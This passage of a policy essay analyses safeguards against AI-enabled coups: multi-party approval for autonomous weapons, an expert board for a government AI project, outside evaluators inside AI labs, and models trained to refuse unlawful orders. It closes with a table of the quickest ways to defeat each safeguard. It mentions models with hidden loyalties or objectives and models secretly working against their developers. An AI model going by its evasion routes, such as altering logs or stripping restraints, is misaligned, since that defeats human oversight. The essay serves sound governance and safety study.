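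Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons act only on orders approved by several people, and suggests that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. If engineers built these checks into the system, the weapons would not move without approval. A president could not simply bypass judges, as George W. Bush did in 2001 when he authorized surveillance without warrants.

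Judges can also approve something they shouldn't. A federal appeals court later concluded that the surveillance court had done so with bulk telephone records. Judges who hear only the government's side depend on it for the facts. It is also doubtful that the Supreme Court would accept a judicial veto over military orders, since the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. The proposal is most plausible for orders to use force inside the United States.

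### A board for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper, based partly on interviews with AI safety experts, sets out seven features that a single government-run AI project should have, but takes no position on whether the government should run one. The most important feature is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority, created by an act of Congress.

The board would control checkpoints for each model: before training starts, after the main stage of training, before the project uses the model for its own work, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. The project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Board members would also have the same access to data centers, information and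 staff as on-site contractors.

Junior staff could stop a training run too. They would need only one designated colleague to carry out the instruction, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could order a halt alone, but the board would decide whether to resume.

Her closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors. Another is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but may reject. She also proposes a special inspector general for the project, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A special inspector general would add expertise, but a president could fire one as easily as an ordinary inspector general.

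The paper appeared nine months before *Slaughter*, which makes the paper's central proposal harder to carry out. Binding authority would make the board useful, but it would also make a court likely to let the president dismiss the board's members. The board would have a better argument against dismissal than the FTC, because it would rule on the government's own project and not on private parties, but that argument is untested. The supermajority rule would hold up better after dismissals if it counted all the seats, including empty ones.

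The board would also miss much of what a president might do wrong, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety. A system that spied on the president's critics could pass every checkpoint if it worked reliably. Her paper leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, although she does want the project to plan for an internal coup.

She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, which means strict rules would probably cause long pauses. A president who believed China was close behind would have an obvious reason to get rid of the rules.

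### Spreading control and access

Forethought is concerned that one person could command all the AI, so its proposed rules for legitimate use would prevent any individual from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several human officers or need approval from several senior officials. The armed forces would buy their systems from more than one developer, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect every system.

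Forethought would base access to an AI system on what the system can do. It would keep military research closely held but have several government bodies supervise it. Tools for finding security flaws would go first to the people who defend important networks. AI that is good at planning and strategy would go to many people, including auditors and members of Congress from every party, so that a president's staff would not be the only ones with its advice.

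If the government did centralize AI development, Forethought would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization, with several organizations licensed to sell access to the models. Congressional committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries would oversee the project. Forethought suggests in a footnote that the legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of the project's top officials.

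In the United States, *Myers* probably rules out the part about removals, since it denied the Senate a veto over them. Congress might have more freedom with a private partner's executives, because the president doesn't appoint them.

A president can't dismiss members of Congress or a rival AI company's employees, so shared access to an AI model is harder to take away than an inspector general's job. But if a single project ran the model on its own computers, its managers could close a committee's accounts within minutes. Access is more secure when several developers have strong models of their own, which is one of Forethought's reasons for opposing centralization. Wider access also gives foreign spies more opportunities to steal secrets, and Forethought accepts that a single project might have better security and face less pressure to race.

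In a Forethought summary of the report, the researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that many leaders might seize power only if they found it easy, so even removable obstacles could prevent most attempts. That is plausible, but such obstacles offer the least protection against a leader who has already decided to seize power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

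In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both pledges went further than the White House Accord's promise of independent auditors.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, access like an employee's. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers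 need the company's approval to publish.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a watchdog's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a separate review that began before the new program. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is serious, but an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. A government agency with a classified project could make the same argument with more legal force.

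OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of organizations but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

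In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less.

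Another conflict is financial, because Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter. The evaluation methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from tests beyond the settings in which researchers run them (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

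Still, deep access is worth having. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

A president could fire an inspector general but not METR's staff. In a government project, however, officials would decide who got a security clearance, and an evaluator without one would see nothing. The company could also end a voluntary arrangement on its own. Congress could make evaluators' access a condition of any government AI contract, but the executive branch would still control the clearances.

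### Models trained to refuse

The last design puts the safeguard in the AI system. Developers write a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Forethought wants these documents to require models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone disable security measures or plant a hidden loyalty. Several independent groups would try to make a model break the rules before anyone relied on it. Reviewers would also search its logs, because an abuse might be visible only across many requests.

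Such a model can't resign, and it has no salary to lose. But someone has to decide what the law is. Trump's 2025 order makes the president's legal interpretations binding on executive branch employees. Officials could easily extend it to the branch's AI systems, and a model that followed the president's reading of the law would refuse him very little. Some dangerous acts, such as using AI to find gaps in the constitution, may also be legal.

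The president could replace an AI model that refuses orders, as he could an official. Engineers can remove a model's restraints with further training, and a project may keep an unrestricted copy for research. Forethought suggests that projects avoid making such copies, or require several people to approve and record their use. It also argues that the armed forces should not deploy AI until it is far more robust, because a single wrong response could cause a catastrophe.

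If a company trained the model, the government couldn't rewrite the model's rules on its own. Forethought counts on this in its report on coups but is less hopeful in a later article, because companies often can't see what government users are doing. The government could also find a supplier with looser terms.

### How the designs could fail

The table compares each design with an ordinary inspector general. The times are rough estimates. Some are based on cases such as the 2025 firings, but nobody has tried most of these designs on an AI project.

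| Design | Quickest way to defeat it | Time needed | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Fire by email | Hours | White House staff and the agency's managers |
| Commission or expert board whose votes the project needs | Replace the members who object | Months, with the project stopped meanwhile | A majority of the Senate |
| Certificate before spending or deployment | Dismiss officials until one signs | Days or weeks | One willing official, or two if the law requires two signatures |
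| Automatic reports and logs | Change what the software records or flags | Hours, possibly unnoticed | A few engineers and their managers |
| Government Accountability Office | Classify the project as intelligence and withhold its records | Days | The agency's leaders |
| Judges who must approve in advance | Act without asking them | Immediate, unless the system needs their approval to run | The officials and engineers who carry out the order |
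| Shared access to one project's models | Close the accounts | Minutes | The project's managers |
| Several developers with strong models | Force them into one project | Months or years | The companies, and probably Congress or the courts |
| Outside evaluators | End the agreement or refuse security clearances | Days | The company or the agency |
| Models trained to refuse | Retrain the model or switch to another | Days or weeks | A small technical team or a different supplier |
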